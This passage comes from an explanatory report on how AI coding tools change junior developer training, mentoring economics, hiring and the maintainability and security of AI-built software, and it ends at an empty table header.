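Some training places aren't worth saving. If AI also took over part of the skilled work, so that a trained developer was worth $180,000 to this firm and $150,000 to a rival, training would lose $5,000 overall. Whether training is worthwhile therefore depends on what skilled developers will be worth, as well as on what beginners can do now.

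### How far a trained person must outperform AI

AI can also make training more valuable by making skilled people more productive. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and may collapse.

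Suppose AI alone can produce $60,000 worth of work a year and a trained developer using AI can produce $240,000, a ratio of 4. If better models raise these figures to $120,000 and $300,000, the ratio falls to 2.5, even though the developer produces more.

A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces X a year, training lasts T years, and the senior keeps what the junior produces during that time. The junior can leave at any point and earn the value of what they can already produce, so the senior has to teach gradually.

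If people discount the future at a rate of *r* a year, a junior with *s* years of training left will stay only if their current output is at most X × e^(−rs), where X is full output. Over T years of training, the senior's total gain, discounted to the start, is X × T × e^(−rT), which is largest when T is 1/r. The junior then starts at X/e, or 37 per cent of full output.

If AI can't match a person at that level, the arrangement can continue as before. If it can, training has to start at a higher level and takes only ln(ratio)/r years, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 20 per cent, training takes five years for any ratio above *e*, about three and a half years for a ratio of 2, and 11 months for 1.2.

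Training is guaranteed to be worthwhile above the threshold and may still be worthwhile below it. To use the threshold, a company would have to know how much AI produces alone and how much a trained person adds, which is hard to measure when both work on the same code.

### Juniors with jobs but weaker mentors

Ide shows that automation can damage training even if no junior loses a job. In the June 2026 version of the model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next. Novices all start with the same ability, while experts differ in skill. An expert can't produce anything unless a fixed set of routine tasks is done. Machines do some of these tasks, and do them better than novices would. Novices do the rest.

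A novice who works beside an expert picks up the expert's tacit knowledge and becomes equally skilled. Novices therefore compete to work with the best experts by accepting lower pay. But wages can't fall below zero, and novices can't borrow, so the best experts have more applicants than places. The weakest experts can't afford novices and produce nothing.

Each working expert trains more than one novice, so the best experts' skills spread from one generation to the next, and the economy grows. Output grows each generation by a factor of the number of novices per expert raised to the power θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

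In Ide's numerical example, each working expert needs 1.7 novices, and automation reduces that to 1.2. With 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts train everyone before automation. Afterwards, those 59 take only 71 novices, and the other 29 go to experts who were previously not good enough to train anyone. All 100 novices still have jobs, but with θ at 0.5, growth drops from 30 per cent a generation to 10 per cent.

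Output nevertheless rises at first. Machines do the newly automated tasks better, which multiplies output by 1.41, and the extra experts who can now produce multiply it by another 1.19. Slower learning then multiplies output by 0.84 each generation.

| Generations after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | −0.2% |
| 4 | −16% |

The discount rate in the illustration suggests that a generation lasts about ten years, so the losses would begin after about thirty years. The best experts have no reason to prevent these losses. They would train more novices if novices could pay for the future value of a training place, but novices have nothing to pay with.

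The opposite happens if AI saves experts enough time to take on more projects. Suppose a senior runs two projects with three juniors on each, and AI reduces the need to two juniors per project. If the senior still runs two projects, the number of juniors falls from six to four, but if the time saved allows four projects, it rises to eight. This increase requires AI to be much better than the juniors it replaces, and it won't happen if supervising the remaining juniors takes up all the senior's time. New kinds of work for novices would also speed up learning, and automating tasks that teach nothing would do no harm.

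In the model, novices learn everything from one mentor. If AI could pass on tacit knowledge, as Ide acknowledges it might, having a weaker mentor would matter less. The model also sets the wage floor at zero, which seems low for developers, whose entry-level jobs are advertised at over $100,000. A higher floor would leave juniors even less able to pay for a good mentor by accepting lower wages.

Nobody has yet tracked whether AI moves juniors to weaker mentors. Ide cites reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and junior developer adverts fell mostly at larger firms. But a small firm can have excellent seniors. The evidence that mentors matter is better. In Emanuel and colleagues' study of a Fortune 500 company, younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more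 likely to poach them, as Becker would have expected.

### Seniors who do the juniors' work with AI

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026. Six were senior engineers, and eight were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work as developers. Yu and Moon call the main pattern "absorption", meaning that seniors now use AI to do tasks they would once have given to a junior, such as routine code, simple debugging and documentation.

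One senior, the founder of a start-up, dismissed many juniors in the second half of 2025 and said it made no difference to productivity. He couldn't think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won, or about $70. Yet he had learned the trade by doing the kind of work juniors do, and he said that who would become the next senior was a serious, unsolved problem. A shortage of seniors would take years to develop, so a few months without juniors could not have revealed one.

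A senior at a large company disagreed. He said he could use AI to do most of the tasks juniors used to handle, but juniors there still did and learned much the same things as before. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at large companies may protect juniors' work. This is a guess worth testing, since he is the only person on his side of the comparison.

The interviews show that absorption happens in some firms and how managers justify it, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, and South Korea is unusual in its very high use of AI and its recent collapse in open recruitment of graduates. The students could describe what they missed at university, but none could compare a junior job before and after AI.

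A much larger survey suggests that managers' willingness to use AI instead of a new junior depends on the task. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff. Half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as data maintenance. The rest read about beginners' tasks that need judgement, such as handling complicated customer enquiries. On a five-point scale, the second group was about half a point less willing to use AI instead of a new junior.

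Of the same managers, 31 per cent expected AI to lead them to hire fewer juniors over the next two years, and 5.5 per cent expected to hire more. For experienced staff, the figures were 25 and 10 per cent. Most expected no change. These are intentions, and they come from manufacturers as well as information and service firms. They still suggest that one way to keep juniors employable is to give them work that requires judgement earlier, although a beginner may not have that judgement yet.

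### What employers have said and done

The business software company Salesforce was early to freeze hiring of software engineers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in December 2024 that it would hire none in 2025 because AI had made its existing engineers over 30 per cent more productive.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, argued the opposite in August 2025. He called replacing juniors with AI one of the dumbest ideas he had heard, because juniors cost the least, are keen to use AI tools, and will be needed as experienced staff ten years later. The last reason is sound for the industry as a whole, but any one company can hope to hire developers trained elsewhere.

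IBM made the most specific promise in February 2026, when its personnel chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. According to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), LaMoreaux said AI could now do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had to rewrite them. Fortune (2026) reports that IBM's new developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

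LaMoreaux argues, according to Tom's Hardware, that a company that stops training people will have to recruit experienced staff from rivals, and that these hires cost more and take longer to learn how the company works. In the example above, this would be a reason to value a trained developer at more than $230,000. For the firm to break even, the new duties would also have to raise the value of a junior's first-year work, beyond what AI can do alone, from $20,000 to $95,000.

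In June, Fortune reported that IBM still planned to triple its hiring. But according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, the company would not disclose the number of hires, so outsiders can't tell how many jobs this means. IBM sells AI to employers, so it benefits if they believe that AI creates junior jobs. IBM's article *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* cites a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 67 per cent of chief executives worldwide said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. That is hard to reconcile with the German managers' answers.

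Anthropic's report *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) says that juniors have become a smaller share of the company's technical hires as AI agents have taken on more work. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of new technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 per cent of all technical staff, according to passages from the full report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). In an internal survey in April 2026, about a fifth of software engineering managers and a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* ("Anthropic publishes internal employment report").

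Anthropic also tripled in size in a year, so a smaller share of juniors doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them. If its technical staff grew from 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to 42. If its technical hires also tripled, it would have hired 27 juniors both times. The managers' answers are better evidence that AI reduced hiring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that some researchers have questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report, since the company sells the agents and was expected to list on the stock market soon.

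### Options for a training programme

An employer that hires juniors has to replace the practice they used to get from simple tasks. The costs below are illustrative, assuming an hourly cost of $60 for a junior and $120 for a senior, 48 working weeks a year, and four juniors per mentor.

| Option | Yearly cost per junior | Best evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day a week without AI, on work that AI would do in half the time | $5,760 | Several experiments found that people learn more without AI | Juniors use AI anyway when a deadline is near |
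| Ten minutes with a senior to explain each of five changes a week before merging them into the shared program | $7,200 | In one experiment, a similar rule prevented most of the harm to learning | The junior repeats an explanation that AI wrote |
| Two hours a week of a senior's time to go over the junior's reviews of AI-written code | $11,520 | Feedback from nearby seniors preceded better code at one company | A busy senior approves everything |
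| Two hours a week of debugging practice, which a senior spends an hour preparing for all four juniors | $7,200 | Debugging suffered most when people learned a new library with AI | The faults are too artificial |
| A mentor paid to spend half their time on four juniors | $28,800 | The same study of feedback | The employer still judges the mentor by their own code |
| A subsidised apprenticeship | $75,000 of public money, to cover the loss in the earlier example | Economic models | The subsidy pays for juniors whom firms would have hired anyway |
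| Changed college courses | Nothing for the employer, but more teaching and supervised exams for the college | AI tools that instructors designed raised exam results | Students who avoid AI get lower marks than those who use it |

None of this evidence comes from a trial that compared training programmes for junior developers at work. The explanation rule and debugging practice are cheap and have some experimental support, so they are a sensible place to start.

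Other professions encourage or require practice without automation. Yu and Moon mention that the US aviation regulator has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand regularly, and that nuclear plant operators must train on simulators to keep their licences. These measures maintain skills that people already have, whereas junior developers still have to acquire theirs. Practice without automation is also harder to enforce in software development than in a cockpit. Even in the preliminary study for the Trio experiment, many people used AI when they were not supposed to.

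A senior can test whether a junior understands a change by pointing to a line and asking what would break without it, since a prediction is harder to fake than an explanation of what the change does. For debugging practice, a company can use copies of its own past failures, which are more realistic than invented ones and show juniors where the system is fragile.

Under supervised review, juniors practise on AI's output. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes such a route for call centres, where a beginner would start by supervising an AI voice agent, then handle difficult calls and later evaluate quality. It is unclear whether firms will pay to redesign careers this way. The route may be harder to follow in software, where a beginner can't easily tell whether code is right. In the Korean interviews, a senior engineer said AI had made code very cheap to generate but that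 checking it was still very expensive.

#### Choosing the tasks

Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work and founded SkillBench, recommends dividing a team's work into small tasks and scoring each one for how much time AI saves and how much a person learns by doing it. The employer then automates the tasks that teach little and keeps those that teach a lot for people. At the online shop whose emails left out the tax, AI would rename a field in 200 files, while a junior would find out why the price was wrong, even if an agent could do it in two minutes. This agrees with Ide's finding that automating tasks with no learning value does no harm. But Beane sells the method, and scores for how much a task teaches are partly guesswork.

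One of the Korean seniors described a sequence of tasks that her team designed for newcomers. They first make a tiny correction, such as adding a missing full stop, and take it through review and release to the live product. The correction is worth almost nothing to the company, but it lets newcomers go through every step of a release with hardly any risk. Later tasks are larger and come with no instructions on how to solve them, and in the end newcomers have to find a problem themselves.

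#### Paying for mentors

Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft have proposed that companies appoint preceptors. The term comes from the training of nurses and doctors, where a preceptor is an experienced practitioner who supervises a beginner on real work. The employer would treat the junior's progress as part of the preceptor's job. This addresses the usual weakness of mentoring, that it gets no credit and stops when the team is busy.

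AI may have made this weakness worse. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits what agents can achieve at Anthropic. Even its non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Time with a junior therefore takes a senior away from directing agents, and the $120 in the table could be far too low for a senior who runs several.

Group coaching uses less of a senior's time. Beane recommends that a senior give a small group of beginners an absurdly difficult goal, such as building a system for a million simultaneous users, and a few days to attempt it with AI. The senior then asks the beginners how they reached their solution and what they assumed.

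#### Subsidies and college courses

A subsidy could cover the firm's loss, but only some of the money would create new places. If a government pays $75,000 for each of 100 juniors and firms would have hired 60 of them anyway, each additional junior costs $187,500. Ide's model also suggests subsidizing places with highly skilled mentors instead of any junior job. Someone would then have to assess the mentors, and companies seeking the subsidy would have an incentive to exaggerate their mentors' skill.

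Rayo prefers to change education so that graduates start work able to do more than AI can alone. He recommends teaching general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. This would move part of the cost from employers to students and colleges.

Marks are a poor guide to whether such courses work. One Korean student got the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one he took without AI than in the one he took with it. He had tried to do assignments without AI but gave up because nearly everyone else was getting almost perfect scores with it. A college that wants students to practise without AI therefore has to test them without it, or it will penalise students who avoid AI.

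Employers can make a similar mistake by measuring the wrong skill. *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor that asks developers questions about their instructions to AI instead of correcting the instructions for them. After 15 developers at the consultancy Accenture used it for an hour, the average quality score of their instructions rose from 63 to 72 out of 100. They improved most at two useful habits, stating constraints and saying what should happen when something goes wrong. But the developers had almost ten years' experience on average, there was no comparison group, and the study did not test whether they could find a fault in the AI's code.

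## Judging whether an AI-built system can be maintained

An AI-built system is software in which AI wrote most of the code, whether or not a developer reviewed it. Maintaining such a system means fixing faults, installing security updates, adapting it to outside changes such as a new tax rate, and adding features.

Maintaining software usually costs more than building it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites Barry Boehm's estimate that maintenance makes up around 70 per cent of the total cost. Suppose a system costs 30 to build and 70 to maintain. If AI cuts the cost of building by 80 per cent, to 6, the total falls from 100 to 76. An increase of about a third in the cost of maintenance would cancel that saving.

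### Programs that nobody understands

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how a program handles some part of the world. Naur called this understanding a theory and considered the code and documents secondary. A person who has the theory can do three things that go beyond what the documents record:

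- explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports
- justify why each part is the way it is
- find a good way to fit in a change, by recognising how the new demand resembles what the program already does

The senior at the online shop had part of such a theory, because they knew that the tax return depended on a sum in an email.

Naur's best example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it and received the full documentation, the annotated code and personal advice from the group that had built it. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have ruined the design, even though the documentation discussed at length the features they should have used. The original group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took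 over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. People notice only when they need a change and nobody knows how to make it properly. Naur thought it impossible to recover a theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. He drew this conclusion from two cases, so "impossible" may be too strong, but many developers who have inherited a system would recognise the difficulty.

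A vibe-coded program starts out dead in Naur's sense, because no person ever understood its code. Its maker may still have part of the theory. The teacher with the school-trip app could explain what every form was for, but not why the code stored the data as it did. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) connects Naur's idea with the newer term "cognitive debt", a lack of understanding that builds up when AI does much of the thinking. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that some researchers use the term for a decline in one person's skills and others for a team's loss of shared understanding. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) warn that the lack of understanding can go unnoticed until the software needs a change or an incident occurs, much as a program's death can in Naur's account.

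Naur's argument that only people can have the theory no longer excludes AI. He reasoned that nobody can write down rules for recognising the relevant similarities, any more than for recognising faces or tunes, but computers now recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written such rules. A more practical obstacle is that an agent may start each session with only the project's files, so if nobody wrote down the reason for a decision, the agent has to guess it.

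### Evidence from people and projects

The most direct way to test maintainability is to have new people change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. Some participants first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each received one of the results at random and had to add another feature without AI.

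Participants who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who extended code written without AI. This difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Code quality scores were nearly identical, at 8.5 and 8.4 out of 10.

The result is reassuring about developers who use AI as an assistant, but less so about AI-built systems. The experiment took place in late 2024, before agents were common, so the original developers probably understood most of the code they submitted. Borg and colleagues also did not randomly assign developers to use AI in the first phase, so those who used it may have been better developers to begin with.

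Studies of real projects cover longer periods, but they measure the code instead of the work of changing it. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Two other increases lasted:

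- Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 per cent.
- Complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42 per cent.

Much of this came from having more code. In a separate model that allowed for the size of each project, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9 per cent. More code means more maintenance, but the 9 per cent figure is a better guide to how much harder the code itself became to maintain. The researchers doubt that complexity alone explains the lost speed, since it would have had to increase about threefold to do so. Another possible reason is that many developers stopped using Cursor.

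*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied a similar method to coding agents. Across 518 projects, warnings rose by about 18 per cent and complexity by about 39 per cent. Projects with no visible earlier use of AI made 36 per cent more commits. Projects that already used AI code editors gained almost no lasting speed, but their complexity rose at least as much.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes almost all of these projects and splits them by whether they contained written instructions for AI, such as coding standards or a rule to run certain checks before finishing. The table covers projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool.

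| Change after adopting an agent | No written instructions | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |

Written instructions could give an agent some of the theory that it would otherwise have to guess. But teams that write them may also be more careful in other ways or use better models. Fewer than 4 per cent of the projects with instructions in this group had any before they started using the agent, so some teams may have written them in response to problems. Given the published margins of error, the gaps in complexity and warnings could also be due to chance. A few pages of instructions take so little effort that they are worth writing anyway, but this evidence is too weak to expect them to halve the damage.

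Another approach is to measure how long AI-written lines survive before someone changes them. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results, so Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that a developer supervised generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works alone, the result depended on the statistical method. Its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together.

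Code can also go unchanged for bad reasons. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by AI with 508 created by people. The AI files received about half as many changes in their first month. They may have needed less repair, but the researchers point out that developers may have avoided code they could not follow, or that nobody may have been using the files.

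Other sources on vibe coding also disagree. Siddeeq and colleagues found that most comparable sources report long-term maintenance costs, but rated the evidence as weak because some report the opposite.

### The burden on open-source maintainers

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but a small group of maintainers has to decide which changes to accept. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studies Microsoft's open-source projects after the preview release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. Copilot officially supported only some programming languages at the time, so the study compares projects in those languages with projects in others.

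The least active contributors made 43.5 per cent more commits after the release, and proposed changes needed 2.4 per cent more rework. Core contributors reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and made 19 per cent fewer commits.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewing took experienced developers away from writing code. The extra reviews alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall in the code they wrote. A developer who spends 10 hours a week reviewing and 20 writing code would need 39 more minutes to do 6.5 per cent more reviews, which is about 3 per cent of their writing time. Either each review took much longer than before, or these developers also wrote less for some other reason.

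Agents have since made proposals far easier to produce. According to GitHub, review time in many projects has grown faster than the number of maintainers, and some contributions would take longer to fix than to rewrite. Xu and colleagues report that in January 2026 the maintainers of the data-transfer tool cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them without revealing real problems. Maintainers also use AI to sort reports and find duplicates, which saves them some review time.

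### Security faults in working apps

An insecure app can work perfectly for its users, so a builder who judges it by its behaviour may never notice the problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports a test of six leading agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The tasks described what the code should do but did not mention security. Depending on the agent, 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the solutions worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code in only 25.1 per cent of tasks. At least 65 per cent of each agent's working solutions were therefore insecure.

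The researchers chose tasks where real software had gone wrong, so their result does not mean that two thirds of all AI-written code is insecure. Asking for secure code may help. Alenezi cites a study in which strict security rules in the specification reduced security defects by 73 per cent, but one result is not enough to rely on.

Finished apps have similar problems. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found broken access control, which lets people see or change things they should not, in 64 per cent of the apps it examined. Small apps were not necessarily safe. The smallest averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, compared with 12.4 for the largest, but had nearly four times as many per 1,000 lines of code.

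The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said publicly that AI had written all of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in code that every visitor's browser downloads. The key let anyone read and change the entire live database without logging in, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster* lists 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use like passwords, and 35,000 email addresses among the exposed data. A Wiz researcher could also have posed as any agent on the site, according to Fortune (2026).

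Databases of this type can safely have a public key if they also have rules about which rows each user may read or change, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* explains. Moltbook had no such rules. Ordinary use would not have revealed this, but the founder could have found out by requesting another user's data without logging in.

### Five checks for a system

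An organisation can judge whether a system is maintainable by having someone who did not build it try to maintain it. Suppose a housing association has an AI-built app that records tenants' repair requests and sends them to contractors. The association could check five things:

1. Rebuild the app from its files. A colleague takes the saved files and instructions to a clean computer and tries to get a working copy running with invented data. If this fails, something essential exists only on the builder's computer or in an online account, and the association could lose the app along with it. The school-trip app would fail this check because its maker could not download it.

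2. Run its tests, then break something on purpose. For example, the colleague makes the app treat a gas leak as a routine repair and runs the tests again. If they still pass, or there are none, nobody can tell when a change has damaged the app, and every update will need checking by hand. When AI writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. The tests should also try to read a tenant's data without logging in.

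3. Have the colleague explain one part and make a timed change. They might predict what happens if no contractor is free, try it, and then add a second phone number for each tenant. They should have the AI tools that a maintainer would normally use. If the change works but the prediction is wrong, the association can alter the app but may not notice when AI alters it badly. If the change takes days or breaks something else, the design is too tangled or too poorly explained for a newcomer. As a rough guide, the mostly professional developers in the Java experiment needed two to three hours to add a feature to an unfamiliar small application.

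4. List everything the app depends on, including code libraries, hosting, paid services, AI models and passwords. If nobody can complete the list, the association will not know which security warnings apply to it, or what will stop working when a supplier closes. AI can speed up security repairs, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes, but someone first has to know that the app contains the faulty part.

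5. Name an owner with the time to maintain the app and the authority to switch it off. If nobody accepts the job, nobody is maintaining the app, however good its code is. The association should find an owner or retire the app before more people come to depend on it.

Some failures are easy to correct. Someone can write a missing list in an afternoon, and an agent can draft missing tests for a person to check. An app that no newcomer can change safely is a bigger problem, and replacing it may cost less than repairing it. A personal tool can fail most of these checks without doing harm.

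### When upkeep cancels the saving

Suppose the housing association's app would have taken 200 hours to build by hand and 5 hours a month to maintain. With AI, it took 40 hours to build but takes 12 hours a month to maintain. The 7 extra hours of maintenance each month use up the 160 hours saved in building after 160/7, or about 23, months.

| Months in use | Total hours, built by hand | Total hours, built with AI |
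|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 |
| 12 | 260 | 184 |
| 23 | 315 | 316 |
| 36 | 380 | 472 |
| 60 | 500 | 760 |

The figure of 12 hours is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If upkeep rose by 42 per cent, as complexity did in the Cursor projects, it would take 7.1 hours and the saving would last more than six years. If AI-written code were no harder to maintain, the saving would never disappear. The association can replace the invented figure with a real one by recording its upkeep hours for a few months.

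The comparison also assumes somebody would have built the app by hand. If the alternative was no app, the association should instead ask whether the app is worth 12 hours a month.

#### If an agent does the upkeep

Suppose an agent takes over two thirds of the upkeep of both apps. The AI-built app would then need 4 hours of a person's time a month to describe changes and check the results, and the app built by hand would need 1.7 hours instead of 5. The AI-built app would still take 2.3 more hours a month, so its initial saving would last 69 months, three times as long as without the agent. If the agent worked only on the AI-built app, the saving would keep growing, because 4 hours is less than the other app's 5, but that comparison would be unfair because the agent could help with both.

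Agents may also be worse at maintaining code written by other agents than code written by people. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent the same follow-up task on two versions of a program, one with parts written by a person and the other with the same parts written by an agent. Both versions passed the same tests before the follow-up task. The study used four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

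In 12 of 16 comparisons, the models succeeded less often on the agent's version. In the largest drop, the success rate fell from 45.2 to 32.0 per cent, so a person would have had to fix 68 of every 100 changes instead of 55. Current agents would fail less often on both versions, but nobody knows whether the gap would remain.

Standard complexity measures mostly failed to predict which follow-up tasks would go wrong. Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors predicted this better. The rise in complexity in the Cursor projects may therefore be a poor guide to how much work it would take an agent to maintain them.

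People still appear to do most of the maintenance. Sawada and colleagues found that humans made 83 per cent of later changes to files that AI had created. But the researchers identified AI by the name attached to each change, so the human share probably includes changes that an agent wrote and a developer saved under their own name.

Before relying on an agent for upkeep, the association can give it the same prediction task and timed change as the colleague, including a request that would break an existing rule. If the agent breaks the rule and the owner cannot tell, either the 4 hours set aside for checking are too few or someone else should do it.

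#### If the tool is cheap enough to discard

Naur's advice to throw away the code and start again is easier to follow when building takes 40 hours instead of 200. Suppose the association rebuilds its app every year and spends only 3 hours a month on small repairs in between. Over five years, it would spend 200 hours on building and 180 on repairs, for a total of 380, compared with 500 for the app built by hand and 760 for keeping the first AI version.

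Each of the four replacements also requires moving the data, testing the new version and showing people how to use it. If this takes more than 30 hours per replacement, the app built by hand takes less work overall, and if it takes more than 95, even keeping the first AI version does. Testing alone could take most of those 30 hours, since testing the school-trip app took more than 24.

The app's rules also have to survive each replacement. Alenezi describes an approach in which the specification is the lasting product and AI can regenerate the code when needed. This works only if people update the specification every time they change the app. Suppose a flood shows that urgent repairs should skip the manager's approval, and someone has an agent change the code without adding the new rule to the specification. After the next rebuild, urgent repairs will wait for approval again.

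## Forecasting whether experienced engineers will run short

Even if AI does most of the maintenance, someone still has to judge whether a change is safe. Whether there will be enough senior engineers to do so depends on how many juniors qualify, how many seniors leave, how much software needs maintenance, and how much of that work AI can take over.

### How today's juniors become tomorrow's seniors

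Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that employ juniors and seniors. Next year's seniors are the current ones who stay, plus the juniors who qualify and stay:

next year's seniors = (1 − a) × seniors + q × (1 − b) × juniors

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year, and *q* is the chance that a junior qualifies in a given year. The number of seniors is stable when new ones replace those who leave, which takes *a* / [*q*(1 − *b*)] juniors for each senior. If *a* is 4 per cent, *b* is 5 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.19, or about 0.21 juniors for each senior.

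AI that makes people more productive lets a firm do the same work with fewer staff, but in the long run the firm still needs the same number of juniors per senior.

The short run is rougher. Each firm in the model has a fixed number of tasks, and a senior completes more of them than a junior. When AI raises everyone's output, the firm still has all its seniors, who can now do most of the work, so it almost stops hiring juniors. Seniors then leave with few people to replace them, and junior hiring recovers. The values in one of Friebel and colleagues' simulations give this path:

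| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | under 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

Each period must last many years, since 41 per cent of seniors leave in each one. The researchers call people who look for their first job in period 1 a "lost cohort", because they get little chance to work and learn, while those who start in period 2 find plenty of openings. In a version of the model where juniors and seniors cannot easily replace each other, the few people hired during the freeze are later well paid, because they qualify when seniors are scarce. Those not hired during the freeze may never catch up. Ide cites research showing that people who enter a weak job market often start at different employers, with lasting effects on their skills and earnings.

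Hiring swings back and forth like this only if a senior does more than (1 − a) / [q(1 − b)] times as much work as a junior. With a smaller productivity gap, hiring would recover smoothly. The threshold is about 1.5 in the simulation but about 5 with the yearly values above. The yearly calculation may understate the risk of swings, because it gives a junior hired last month the same chance of qualifying as one hired four years ago. If every junior needs several years of training, firms take longer to find out that they have hired too few or too many.

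Only faster learning permanently changes the ratio of juniors to seniors. If AI doubled *q* to 40 per cent, the profession would need about 105 juniors for every 1,000 seniors instead of 210. A permanent fall in the number of juniors could therefore mean that training has improved.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Firms can always find as many juniors as they want.
- The amount of work is fixed. In an extension of the model, lower costs attract new firms. If customers respond strongly enough to lower prices, AI first causes a boom in junior hiring, and the freeze comes later, when the boom's juniors have become seniors.
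- Juniors and seniors leave at constant rates, and juniors learn only by doing the firm's tasks.
- Firms can hire and dismiss people at no cost. They never hire extra juniors just to have more seniors later, even in a version where a firm's own seniors are more productive than outsiders. Firms have similar reasons to train too few people in Garicano and Rayo's model.

Friebel and colleagues compared the model with 618,471 job postings from 55 technology and platform firms between 2018 and 2025. After 2022, more of these firms went a quarter without advertising a junior job, and junior postings fell relative to senior ones. The researchers think the falling ratio is more consistent with AI speeding up learning than with AI raising productivity, though they call the evidence descriptive. Three years of data are not enough to distinguish a permanent change from a long hiring freeze. The experiments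 with programmers also give little reason to think that ordinary AI tools speed up learning.

### A worked forecast

The example starts with 1,000 seniors and 210.5 juniors and uses the yearly rates above. Each year 40 seniors leave and 40 juniors replace them. The 4 per cent leaving rate is a reasonable assumption, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections imply that at least 85,000 of about 1.9 million developers and testers, or about 4.5 per cent, leave the occupation each year.

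Now suppose the number of juniors falls by 19 per cent, to 170.5, and never recovers. The figure matches the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations, but here it is only an illustration. Only 32.4 juniors now qualify and stay each year, so after *n* years the number of seniors is

810 + 190 × 0.96^n.

The table compares this with two three-year interruptions. In one, nobody qualifies. In the other, firms hire no juniors, but the juniors they already employ continue to qualify.

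| Years from the start | 19% fewer juniors for good | Nobody qualifies for three years | No junior hiring for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
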